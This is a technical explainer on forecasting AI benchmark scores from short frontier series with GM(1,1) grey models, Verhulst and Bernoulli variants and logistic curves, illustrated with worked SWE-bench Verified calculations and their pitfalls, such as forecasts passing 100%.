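# Forecasting AI benchmark scores from short series with grey models and saturation curves

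## Benchmark scores as short time series

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, usually by the percentage they solve. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and forecasters extrapolate them to estimate what later models will be able to do. The main difficulty is that a benchmark often yields fewer than a dozen record scores before the best models come close to full marks, and early forecasts have to rely on four or five.

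Two kinds of forecasting model can work with so few data points. Grey models, whose basic form is GM(1,1), fit a simple equation to the running total of a short series and produce exponential forecasts. Saturation curves are S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling, the highest score an AI model can reach. How well either suits a benchmark depends on how its scores are produced.

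### From test results to a frontier series

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, is a typical case. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 tasks, each based on a real, resolved issue from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, which it has to edit. Hidden tests are then run on the result. Some of these tests failed before the original human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is fixed. The rest passed both before and after, and check that the edit broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks.

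A score like this is somewhat noisy because a different 500 tasks would have given a slightly different result. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) approximates the standard error of a score s (written as a fraction) on n tasks as √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 76.8% on 500 tasks, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The paper uses a smaller effective n, which makes the standard error larger.

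Forecasters usually keep only the frontier series, the running best score over time, and drop every model that set no record. For example, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of language models since 2018, lists four SWE-bench Verified results for July 2026, the benchmark's busiest month. In order of release, they are 95.0 for Claude Fable 5, 96.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.4 for Kimi K3 and 97.0 for Claude Opus 5. All but Kimi K3 enter the frontier series, although its score would have been a record a month earlier.

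This filtering shortens the series considerably. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Its frontier series had seven points for MMLU (general knowledge), eight for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), nine for MATH (competition mathematics), and ten each for GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs).

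A frontier series never falls, by construction, so a lucky high score remains the record until another model beats it. The points are irregularly spaced because companies choose when to release models. Three records were set in July 2026, while other gaps last months. A period without progress adds no points and appears only as a long gap, which a method will miss if it numbers the points 1, 2, 3 and ignores the dates.

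Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, and the real limits may be tighter. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that errors in a test can hold scores below 100%, and that random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. Near the top of the scale, equal gains in points stop representing equal progress. Moving from 95% to 97% removes two fifths of the failures, while moving from 50% to 60% removes only one fifth.

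For this reason, many analysts convert scores to log-odds (also called the logit), the logarithm of the share solved divided by the share not solved. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, tries this conversion among others because it spreads out scores that crowd near 0% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and the step from 95% to 97% is 0.53. The scale has no upper limit, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line on it.

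### The pace of saturation

Frontier series stay short because benchmarks saturate, meaning that top scores get so close to the ceiling, or to each other, that the test no longer separates models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it rose from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025, and on OSWorld, which covers ordinary desktop tasks, from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

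In early 2026, Stanford HAI put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 76.8%. Five months later, the best score was 97.0%. In the same survey, Stanford HAI also describes 2025 performance on this test as "close to 100%", but that figure is relative to a human baseline, not a raw score. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a language test from 2018, distinguished between models for about two years and MMLU for about four, and expects SWE-bench Verified to do so for about two.

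Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their index measures how tightly the top five models' scores cluster relative to the noise, so a benchmark can rate as highly saturated while every model is still far from a perfect score. They call this stagnation and warn that a new kind of model can end it.

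A pause in a short series looks just like the approach to a ceiling, so a forecaster can mistake one for the other. SWE-bench Verified went through such a pause. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A forecaster could reasonably have inferred a ceiling between 80% and 90%, but the record reached 97.0% in July. OpenAI had also found that models had seen answers in training, which may explain some of the gain, but a curve fitted in February with a ceiling of 85% would still have missed by 12 points.

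### Three ways to forecast a score

The most direct method extends the frontier series with a growth curve. The forecaster chooses a formula for the score as a function of the date, fits it to the known scores, and reads off a later value. A straight line assumes the same gain in points every year, and an exponential assumes the same percentage gain. The logistic curve is a symmetric S that grows almost exponentially at first. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, earlier than the logistic and then approaches its ceiling more slowly. GM(1,1) belongs with these because the series is its only input. All of these methods are easy to apply, but they use the date as a proxy for everything that improves models, so they work only while those causes continue at the same pace.

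A second method starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) models the score as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Putting a date on such a forecast also requires predicting how compute will grow. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months, which means it grows tenfold in about two and a half years. The method is hard to apply in practice because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, which has become a major source of gains.

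The third method predicts from a capability index, a single number per model that analysts estimate from its results on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted one to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The forecaster extends the trend in C, which rose by about 0.55 units a year at the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data, and then converts the result into a score. This gives a longer series than a single benchmark would, because C keeps rising after any one test has saturated. The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues accept is false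 but adopt for simplicity. New benchmarks are a problem for this method too, because when nearly all models score close to zero on one, the data hardly constrain its difficulty and the fit tends to overestimate it.

### Fit to known data and accuracy on later data

All these methods fit constants to past scores, and a close fit is easily mistaken for a good forecast. *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), from the statistical software maker SAS, quotes the statistician's warning: "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." Krakauer, for example, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to each of his five frontier AI series and chose among them by AIC, a measure that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra constants. He selected a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%, a score no model can get, for HumanEval and a straight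 line, which eventually passes 100%, for GSM8K and MATH. These choices may be adequate for describing past growth, which was his aim, but they would fail as forecasts.

Forecasters can check a method with a backtest, in which they fit it to earlier data only and compare its forecasts with later data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* calls the later stretch the hold-out period and lets the forecasts use only information from the fitting period. Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest with an expanding window. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted their methods to the first group and tested them on the second, then fitted them to the first two and tested them on the third, and so on. This gives several tests from one data set, though the earliest tests use very little data.

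Two measures of error recur in this literature. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (actual − forecast)² ).

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same unit as the scores and gives large misses extra weight. Misses of 2, 2 and 8 points average 4 points, but their RMSE is 4.9. Papers that write scores as fractions report the RMSE the same way, so 0.10 means ten points. The percentage error divides the miss by the actual score, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the size of that error over many forecasts, ignoring its sign. Percentage errors can mislead on benchmark scores. If the forecast is 90% and the actual score is 97%, the error is only 7.2%, but the forecast share of unsolved tasks is 10%, more than three times the true share of 3%. The same 7-point miss on an actual score of 10% would be an error of 70%.

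Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, lists a large sample of forecast errors and a comparison against reasonable alternatives among the accepted requirements for evaluating forecasts. A backtest on a single short series cannot meet the first requirement, because holding back one value yields only one error.

### The example series

The methods below use the same four SWE-bench Verified scores, as Kaliaperumal lists them, with a fifth held back as a check. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

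| Date | Model | Score (%) | Months since previous | Gain (points) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | – | – | −0.04 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 7 | 23.5 | 0.97 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 6 | 4.3 | 1.20 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1 | 5 | 8.3 | 1.74 |
| July 2026 (held back) | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 3 | 11.9 | 3.48 |

The four scores are roughly six months apart, which suits methods that assume equal steps. To keep that spacing, the series omits a record score of 74.9 that GPT-5 set in August 2025. The held-back score from July 2026 comes only three months, or about half a step, after the last fitted score, so a forecast one full step ahead is for autumn 2026.

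Growth in the series slows sharply in 2025 and then picks up. On the log-odds scale, the score rises almost as much in the last three months (1.73) as in the eighteen months before them (1.78). No smooth S-curve with a ceiling of 100% quite matches this pattern.

The series also shows that one accurate forecast proves little about a model. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable constants, so it fits all four scores exactly. It gives 97.5% for July 2026, half a point from the true value, but 119% for October, which is above the maximum possible score.

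Some of the scores come from developers and others from independent testers. Kaliaperumal marks the 85.1 as OpenAI's own figure and gives the same model 82.6 on an independent test set-up. The 97.0 also comes from an independent source. Differences of a few points between forecast and outcome may therefore reflect how the testers ran the benchmark. The list is also an incomplete record of the best scores, since OpenAI gave the best score in February 2026 as 80.9, above the 76.8 listed for the preceding November.

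## How GM(1,1) turns four scores into a forecast

GM(1,1) belongs to grey system theory, which Deng Julong introduced in *Control problems of grey systems* (1982). The colour refers to how much an analyst knows about a system. *Grey-informed neural network for time-series forecasting* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a white system as one with complete information, a black system as one that is entirely unknown, and a grey system as one in between. Liu (2016), in *Editorial for definitions of key terms in grey systems theory*, describes the field as the study of problems with "small data and poor information", a description that fits a benchmark with four record scores well.

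GM(1,1) means a grey model with a first-order differential equation (the first 1) and a single variable (the second). Wei and Xie (2020), in *On unified framework for continuous-time grey models*, trace grey forecasting to the assumption that many energy-like systems accumulate and release energy exponentially. GM(1,1) therefore produces exponential forecasts whether or not the data follow an exponential curve.

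### The algorithm

GM(1,1) needs positive values at equal intervals, and Wei and Xie set the minimum at four. Let x0(1), x0(2), …, x0(n) be the scores. The forecaster first adds them into a running total,

x1(k) = x0(1) + x0(2) + … + x0(k),

and then averages each total with the one before it:

z(k) = ½[x1(k − 1) + x1(k)], for k = 2, …, n.

Next comes an ordinary least-squares fit, which finds the straight line that best relates each score to the matching average:

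x0(k) = −a z(k) + b.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a the development coefficient and b the grey action quantity in *Direction-Dependent Applicability of Grey Forecasting Models for Spatiotemporal Chloride Concentration Prediction*, which tests grey models on salt penetrating concrete. The growth rate per step is roughly −a, so a negative a means growth. b is the score on the line where the running total is zero.

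The line makes each score equal to a constant plus a fixed share of the running total so far. With a country's yearly fuel use, the running total is the fuel burned to date, but a running total of benchmark scores doesn't correspond to any real quantity and is only a step in the calculation.

The fourth step treats the line as an approximation to a differential equation,

dx1/dt + a x1 = b.

Here the score stands in for the rate at which the total grows, and z stands in for the total itself. The solution that starts from the first score is

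x̂1(k) = (x0(1) − b/a) e^(−a(k − 1)) + b/a,

where the hat marks a value that comes from the model. Finally, the forecaster subtracts neighbouring totals to get back to scores: x̂0(k) = x̂1(k) − x̂1(k − 1). Up to k = n these are fitted values, and beyond that they are forecasts.

The fourth step is slightly inconsistent, because a and b come from one equation and go into the solution of another. According to *Grey Power Models Based on Optimization of Initial Condition and Model Parameters* (2012), Deng himself pointed out that the differential equation does not follow from the fitted line and only approximates it. The fitted line implies that scores grow by a factor of (1 − a/2)/(1 + a/2) per step, whereas the differential equation implies e^(−a). With a = −0.08 both factors are 1.083. With a = −1 they are 3 and 2.72, so GM(1,1) cannot correctly continue a series that exactly triples at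 each step. Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Improved GM(1,1) model based on Simpson formula and its applications*, remove the mismatch by changing the averaging rule and solving the fitted difference equation directly. Their version reproduces any exact exponential. The correction is negligible for a benchmark whose scores rise by a few per cent per step.

### The example by hand

The table applies these steps to the four SWE-bench Verified scores introduced above, treating them as equally spaced.

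| Step k | Date | Score x0 | Running total x1 | Average z | Fitted value or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2024 | 49.0 | 49.0 | – | – |
| 2 | May 2025 | 72.5 | 121.5 | 85.25 | 71.8 |
| 3 | November 2025 | 76.8 | 198.3 | 159.90 | 77.9 |
| 4 | April 2026 | 85.1 | 283.4 | 240.85 | 84.5 |
| 5 | October 2026 | – | – | – | 91.7 |
| 6 | April 2027 | – | – | – | 99.4 |
| 7 | October 2027 | – | – | – | 107.8 |

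The least-squares fit uses the three rows that have an average. Their mean z is 162.0 and their mean score is 78.13. The slope of the line is the sum of the products of the deviations from these means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of z:

−a = 984.5 / 12,112.3 = 0.0813.

So a = −0.0813, and b = 78.13 − 0.0813 × 162.0 = 64.97. This makes b/a equal to −799.3, and the solution becomes

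x̂1(k) = 848.3 × e^(0.0813(k − 1)) − 799.3.

At k = 2 the modelled total is 120.8, and subtracting the first score leaves a fitted value of 71.8. Each later fitted value is 1.0847 times the one before it, because e^0.0813 = 1.0847.

The model fits the known scores closely, with errors of 0.7, 1.1 and 0.6 points, or 1.0% of the score on average. Its forecasts are plausible for October 2026 and barely possible for April 2027. The October 2027 forecast is impossible because it puts the share of tasks solved at 107.8%, above the maximum of 100%.

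A forecaster who checked the published rules of thumb for GM(1,1) would not have found this problem. *Comparison of ARIMA and GM(1,1) models for prediction of hepatitis B* includes a table that links the development coefficient, a, to how far ahead the model can predict. The table rates the model as suitable for medium- and long-term prediction if −a is at most 0.3. In the example, −a is only 0.08, yet the forecast passes 100% about a year after the last score. The rule doesn't limit the level of the forecast or account for the length of each time step.

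### The ratio test

Before fitting GM(1,1), forecasters usually check the ratios of successive values, x0(k − 1)/x0(k). Hua and colleagues give the standard condition for a series of n values: each ratio must lie between

e^(−2/(n + 1)) and e^(2/(n + 1)).

For n = 4, the limits are 0.670 and 1.492. The example's ratios are 49.0/72.5 = 0.676, 72.5/76.8 = 0.944 and 76.8/85.1 = 0.902, so the series passes.

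In an exact exponential with development coefficient a, every ratio equals e^a, so the condition requires a to lie between −2/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 1), or between −0.4 and 0.4 for four values. This rules out series that change too much from one step to the next. The condition becomes stricter as the series gets longer. With ten values, every ratio must lie between 0.834 and 1.199.

A series that doubles at each step fails the test even though it is perfectly exponential, while a flat or slowly levelling series passes. The test therefore does not check whether a series is exponential. Hua and colleagues saw this in their concrete data, where salt concentration fell roughly exponentially with depth but none of the ratios in the two depth series passed. At a fixed depth, the concentration rose almost linearly over time, and 43% and 29% of the ratios in those two series passed. They kept all four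 series and treated the pass rate as a diagnostic.

The test is uninformative for benchmark scores near the ceiling. Once a score is above 67.1%, even a jump to 100% gives a ratio within the limits for four values. A frontier series that starts above 67.1% therefore passes automatically, even though an exponential forecast for this kind of series will soon exceed 100%.

### A fitted exponential

The impossible forecast follows directly from the algebra. Subtracting neighbouring totals cancels the constant b/a:

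x̂0(k) = (x0(1) − b/a)(e^(−a(k − 1)) − e^(−a(k − 2)))
= (1 − e^a)(x0(1) − b/a) e^(−a(k − 1)), for k ≥ 2.

After the fit, only the last factor changes with k, so x̂0(k)/x̂0(k − 1) = e^(−a) at every step. A positive forecast series therefore grows or shrinks at a constant percentage rate or, in the limiting case a = 0, stays flat. Its growth cannot slow as it approaches a ceiling. If a is negative, the forecast must eventually pass 100%, and the data affect only when that happens.

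Wei and Xie reach the same result from the differential equation. If the running total is the integral of the scores, then differentiating dx1/dt + a x1 = b removes b and leaves

dx/dt = −a x,

where x is the score itself. This is the standard equation for exponential growth or decay. On this reading, GM(1,1) is a way of fitting a simple differential equation to a few points, and the running total is a numerical shortcut for the integral. An exponential fitted by ordinary regression to the logarithms of the last three scores gives nearly the same forecasts: 91.5, 99.1 and 107.4.

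Wei and Xie also propose a replacement, integral matching, which works on the scores directly and estimates the starting level together with the growth rate. When the points are equally spaced, the growth rate is the same as in GM(1,1). In their simulations, the new starting level gave smaller errors, both on the fitted data and in forecasts. Applied to the four benchmark scores, integral matching gives 92.7, 100.5 and 109.0, which is no improvement because it still fits an exponential, the wrong shape for these scores.

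Even without a hard ceiling, this shape makes GM(1,1) overshoot when growth is steady. One series from Hua and colleagues has salt concentrations of 0.016%, 0.073%, 0.143% and 0.200% at 40-day intervals. From these four points, GM(1,1) forecast 0.310% and then 0.483%. The measured values were 0.270% and 0.322%, so the second forecast was 50% too high. Over the four one-step forecasts for this series, GM(1,1)'s total error was 21.6% of the total measured concentration, compared with 3.9% for a straight line.

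### The first score drops out

The first score in GM(1,1) also has no effect on any later fitted value or forecast, which matters a great deal when there are only four scores. Tien (2009) examined this property in *A new grey prediction model FGM(1, 1)*, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the first score changes by some amount c. Every running total then changes by c, and so does every average z. The scores on the left-hand side of the regression, x0(2) to x0(n), stay the same. Moving all the points sideways by c leaves the slope of the line unchanged, so a is the same as before, and the intercept becomes b + ac. The only other place where the first score enters is the factor x0(1) − b/a, which becomes

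x0(1) + c − (b + ac)/a = x0(1) − b/a.

The two changes cancel. If the example had started at 10.0 instead of 49.0, b would be 68.1 instead of 65.0, but the forecasts would still be 91.7, 99.4 and 107.8. The value of b therefore has no meaning on its own, since it depends on a first score that does not affect the forecasts.

So the model effectively fits two constants to three of the four scores, which leaves only one degree of freedom. The 1% average error is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right, since many smooth two-constant curves would come about as close to 72.5, 76.8 and 85.1.

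The score that drops out is the one that shows the slowdown. Without it, the gains are 4.3 and 8.3 points, which look like accelerating growth.

The ratio test, however, uses the first score. The example passes because 49.0/72.5 is just above the lower limit. With a first score of 48.5, it would have failed, although the forecasts would have been identical. By the formula given earlier, a score of 49% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so whether this series passes is close to chance.

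In *A Novel Discrete Grey Model and Its Application*, Wu, Jiang and Li show that the first value doesn't affect the forecast in the discrete version of the model either. To make it count, they insert an arbitrary number before it, so that the first real value becomes the second. Doing the same with GM(1,1) makes the forecast in the benchmark example worse. All four scores now affect the fit, and because an exponential can't represent the later slowdown, the steep early rise increases the growth rate to 16% per step and the October 2026 forecast to 102.0.

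### Noise in the running total

Papers on grey models often recommend the running total because it makes irregular data look regular. *Research on the coupled dynamics and prediction of Macao’s tourism-economy-ecosystem*, for example, says it reduces the randomness of the original data and reveals clearer patterns. This is partly right, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. If each score has an independent error of about 2 points, the total of four scores has a typical error of 4 points. That is 1.4% of the total of 283.4, while an error of 2 points is 2.4% of the last score alone.

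But the forecaster wants scores, and subtracting one total from the next brings the full 2-point error back. The errors also affect the regression. Its left-hand side consists of the raw scores, and half of each score's error enters the average z on the right-hand side, since z(k) contains half of x0(k). Each error then stays in every later total. In the example, the fourth modelled total is within 0.1% of the true one, but a close match between totals means little because any series of positive numbers produces a smoothly rising sum.

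A change in the last score shows how much noise gets through. Replacing OpenAI's own 85.1 for GPT-5.5 with the independent result of 82.6 mentioned earlier cuts the growth rate from 8.5% to 6.8% per step:

| Last score used | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.1 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 107.8 |
| 82.6 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 100.3 |

A difference of 2.5 points in one score becomes 3.7 points at the first forecast and 7.6 at the third.

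Longer series reduce this problem slowly. Wei and Xie simulated two linked series with known coefficients, added noise and repeated the fit 1,000 times for each combination of series length and noise level. With 21 points and the strongest noise, the estimates of a coefficient with a true value of −0.25 averaged −0.249, but their standard deviation was 0.61, so a single fit could easily get the sign wrong. With 101 points, the standard deviation was still 0.22. Their system has more coefficients than GM(1,1), so the figures do not carry over directly, but no benchmark has a frontier series of even 21 points at regular intervals.

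### Equal spacing

The running total also explains why the spacing of the points matters. Adding scores approximates the area under the score curve with rectangles, each one step wide. When the gaps differ, the rectangles should have different widths. Wei and Xie give the general formula

x1(k) = h(1)x0(1) + h(2)x0(2) + … + h(k)x0(k),

where h(1) = 1 and each later h is the time since the previous point. To recover a score, the forecaster divides the difference between two totals by the gap between them.

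The four scores in the example are 7, 6 and 5 months apart. Using these gaps instead of equal steps lowers the forecasts for October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027 by about one point, to 90.8, 98.5 and 106.8, so equal steps are a reasonable approximation here.

They would be a poor approximation for the full list of records, three of which fall in July 2026. A forecaster who numbers the records and fits GM(1,1) to 85.1, 95.0, 96.2 and 97.0 gets growth of about 1% per step, because the 85.1 does not affect the fitted growth rate. Each step is then one more record, and the model does not predict when the next record will come. Because release dates are uneven, the forecaster has to either discard records to get a regular series or use the weighted formula.

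### Modelling failures instead of successes

A simple way to keep the forecasts below 100% is to model the error rate, the percentage of tasks that the best model fails. The series is then 51.0, 27.5, 23.2 and 14.9. Its running totals are 51.0, 78.5, 101.7 and 116.6, and the averages of consecutive totals are 64.75, 90.1 and 109.15. The least-squares line has a = 0.278 and b = 46.3. Because a is positive, the forecast error rate falls by about 24% each half-year, since it is multiplied by e^(−0.278) = 0.758.

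| Date | Actual error rate | Modelled error rate | Score from the error-rate model | Score from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 27.5 | 28.1 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| November 2025 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| April 2026 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| October 2026 | – | 12.2 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| April 2027 | – | 9.2 | 90.8 | 99.4 |
| October 2027 | – | 7.0 | 93.0 | 107.8 |

The two models use the same information, and their fitted scores differ by less than a point, but their forecasts for a year and a half after the last score are almost 15 points apart. They diverge because subtracting an exponential from 100 does not give another exponential. Straight lines fitted to the successes and to the failures would give the same forecast, because 100 minus a straight line is another straight line.

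The usual checks favour modelling success rates, even though that model forecasts an impossible 107.8%. The ratios of successive error rates are 1.85, 1.19 and 1.56, and two of the three exceed the ratio test's upper limit of 1.492. The error-rate model also fits the known data less closely, with an RMSE of 1.4 points against 0.8 for the success-rate model.

Whether the error rates pass the test depends on which version the forecaster uses. Bao and colleagues (2018) use fixed limits of 0.1353 and 7.383 for series of any length, and the error rates pass easily under their rule.

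Another common remedy is to add a constant to every value, which moves the ratios closer to 1. Ziliang (2004), in *Building grey model GM(1,1) with translation transformation*, derives a range of suitable constants. Adding 25 to each error rate gives 76.0, 52.5, 48.2 and 39.9, which passes the standard test. After subtracting the 25, the forecast scores are 89.3, 93.7 and 97.6, but the next one, for April 2028, is 101.0. The shifted series shrinks towards zero, so the error rate heads towards −25% and the scores are no longer kept below 100%. Adding a constant amounts to assuming where the scores will level off, and passing the ratio test doesn't support that assumption.

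Modelling the unshifted error rate assumes a ceiling of exactly 100%, which is too high if some tasks are faulty. Some grey models instead treat the ceiling as a separate quantity. A logistic curve grows almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling, so GM(1,1) on the success rate can approximate it there. Near the ceiling, the remaining distance shrinks almost exponentially, which suits GM(1,1) on the error rate. The example scores run from 49% to 85%, mostly between these two regions, where a logistic curve follows neither exponential pattern.

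## Grey models with a ceiling, and how grey forecasts have performed

GM(1,1) has no term to slow its growth. The grey Verhulst model adds one, and is named after Pierre-François Verhulst, the nineteenth-century mathematician who proposed the logistic curve for population growth. According to *Grey Models for Short-Term Queue Length Predictions for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2019), GM(1,1) may do poorly on S-shaped series that level off, and analysts generally use the Verhulst model for these.

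### The Verhulst equation

The Verhulst model replaces the constant b of GM(1,1) with b times a square:

x0(k) = −a z(k) + b z(k)².

The matching differential equation is

dx1/dt + a x1 = b x1².

For a series that grows and then levels off, a and b are both negative. The first term raises growth in proportion to the level already reached, and the squared term lowers it. The two cancel when x1 = a/b, which is the ceiling, K. The solution that starts from the first value is a logistic curve:

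x̂1(k) = K / (1 + (K/x1(1) − 1) e^(a(k − 1))).

In this model x1 levels off, so if x1 is the running total of the scores, as in GM(1,1), the scores themselves must eventually fall to zero. *On unified framework for nonlinear grey system models* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the model as one for series shaped like an inverted U. *An alternative approach to estimating the parameters* (Evans, 2014) applies a generalised version to such a series, the amount of steel Britain used per pound of output between 1891 and 2012.

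Benchmark records do not behave like this. The four SWE-bench Verified scores in the running example add up to 283.4, and the Verhulst model puts the ceiling of the total at 375, which leaves about 92 points for all future scores combined. Its forecasts are therefore 55.8% for October 2026 and 28.3% for April 2027, although a frontier series cannot fall.

For S-shaped data, analysts therefore often skip the addition. They treat the original series as x1 and subtract each value from the next to get x0, as *Solve the Refugee Crisis with Data* (2024) does with refugee numbers. For a benchmark, x0 is the gain since the previous score, and z is the average of the two scores. The example has gains of 23.5, 4.3 and 8.3 points at average scores of 60.75, 74.65 and 80.95. Least squares gives a = −1.231 and b = −0.01456, so the ceiling is 84.5%.

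This ceiling is lower than the April 2026 score of 85.1%, which was one of the four scores in the fit. The curve predicts 83.7% for July 2026, when the actual record was 97.0%. Progress slowed in 2025, and the fitted curve levels off as if that slowdown were the approach to a ceiling. The ceiling can fall below the last score because the regression fits the gains between scores, not the scores themselves. Gains are also noisier than scores. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, a gain has a typical error of 2.8 points. Replacing OpenAI's 85.1% for GPT-5.5 with the independent result of 82.6% lowers the ceiling to 81.6%.

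A logistic curve is defined by its ceiling, its growth rate and its position in time. The Verhulst model estimates the ceiling and growth rate, then sets the position so that the curve passes exactly through the first score. The first score therefore affects the forecast, whereas it does not affect a GM(1,1) forecast. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% only has to estimate the growth rate. In the example, the forecast for October 2026 is then 93.1%, nine points higher than with a fitted ceiling.

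### A free exponent

The nonlinear grey Bernoulli model replaces the square with an adjustable power γ:

x0(k) = −a z(k) + b z(k)^γ, where γ ≠ 1.

Setting γ = 0 gives GM(1,1), and γ = 2 gives the Verhulst model. The free exponent allows asymmetric S-curves. When the forecaster applies the model to the scores themselves and γ is above 1, the ceiling is (a/b)^(1/(γ − 1)), and growth is fastest when the score reaches a fraction γ^(−1/(γ − 1)) of the ceiling. This fraction is 50% for γ = 2 and 44% for γ = 1.5, and it tends to 37%, the value for a Gompertz curve, as γ approaches 1.

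The exponent is a third constant to fit. A series of n scores supplies n − 1 equations, one for each pair of neighbouring scores, so four scores give three equations for three constants. *Forecasting medical waste in Istanbul using a novel nonlinear grey Bernoulli model* nevertheless sets the minimum at four values. For the example's running total, an exponent of −0.21 satisfies all three equations exactly.

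| Model | Fitted constants | Average fit error (points) | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM(1,1) | 2 | 0.8 | 91.7 | 99.4 |
| Verhulst, running total | 2 | 8.3 | 55.8 | 28.3 |
| Verhulst, scores | 2 | 2.5 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Verhulst, scores, ceiling set to 100% | 1 | 3.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Bernoulli, running total | 3 | 0.2 | 96.1 | 109.5 |

The Bernoulli model has by far the closest fit and is the first to pass 100%. Of the Verhulst versions that use the scores directly, the one with the assumed ceiling fits worse but is more plausible.

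A free exponent can also improve a forecast for reasons unrelated to the shape of the data. In *Grey Power Models Based on Optimization of Initial Condition and Model Parameters*, Jong generated an exact exponential, fitted several models to its first five values and forecast the next two. GM(1,1) missed by 3.6% and 4.1%. A version with a better averaging rule and starting value missed by 1.0% and 1.3%, and adding an exponent of −0.1 reduced the errors to 0.3% and 1.1%. The correct exponent for an exponential is 0, so this last small improvement must come from offsetting the method's approximation errors.

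The fractional Bernoulli model in *Forecasting CO2 Emissions Using A Novel Grey Bernoulli Model* also makes the order of accumulation adjustable. An order of 1 gives the ordinary running total, and other values weight old and new data differently. The model then has four constants to fit, which are a, b, the exponent and the order. Four scores cannot determine them, and ten scores give only five more equations than constants.

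### Discrete, rolling and corrected versions

Discrete versions forecast each value directly from the previous one and so avoid the switch from a difference equation to a differential equation. For the Verhulst model, Zhao, Shou and Wang (2020), in *Prediction of the Number of Patients Infected with COVID-19*, derive such a version from reciprocals:

1/x1(k) = β + (1 − α)/x1(k − 1).

Here α and β follow from a and b, so there are no extra constants. The ceiling is still a/b, so a discrete version would not have corrected the 84.5% in the example.

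Rolling versions fit the model only to a window of the latest few values, forecast the next one, then drop the oldest value and repeat. They adapt quickly when growth changes. They add no constant to the equation, but the forecaster has to choose the window's length, and Evans notes that there is no rule for this. On a benchmark with ten record scores, a window of four allows only six one-step tests.

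Error-corrected grey models fit a second model, often a Fourier series (a sum of sine and cosine waves), to the errors of the first and add its predictions to the forecast. Even a series with just a constant term, one sine wave and one cosine wave adds three parameters to fit. A grey model fitted to four scores leaves only three fitted errors, so the correction would reproduce all of them, including the noise.

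### Accuracy on later data

Searches in English and Chinese found no study that applies grey models to AI benchmark scores, so the evidence on the models' accuracy comes from other fields.

Comert, Begashaw and Huynh (2020), in *Improved Grey System Models for Predicting Traffic Parameters*, ran one of the larger tests. They used road data from California, Virginia and Oregon, recorded every one to five minutes, and forecast one step ahead. Among the competitors was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a value from earlier values and earlier errors. These are the RMSEs for traffic speed, in miles per hour:

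| Data set | ARIMA | GM(1,1) | Verhulst | Verhulst with Fourier correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 3.56 | 2.01 | 3.27 | 1.60 |
| Virginia | 2.98 | 1.98 | 3.02 | 1.45 |
| Oregon | 3.20 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 1.41 |
| California | 3.20 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 1.56 |

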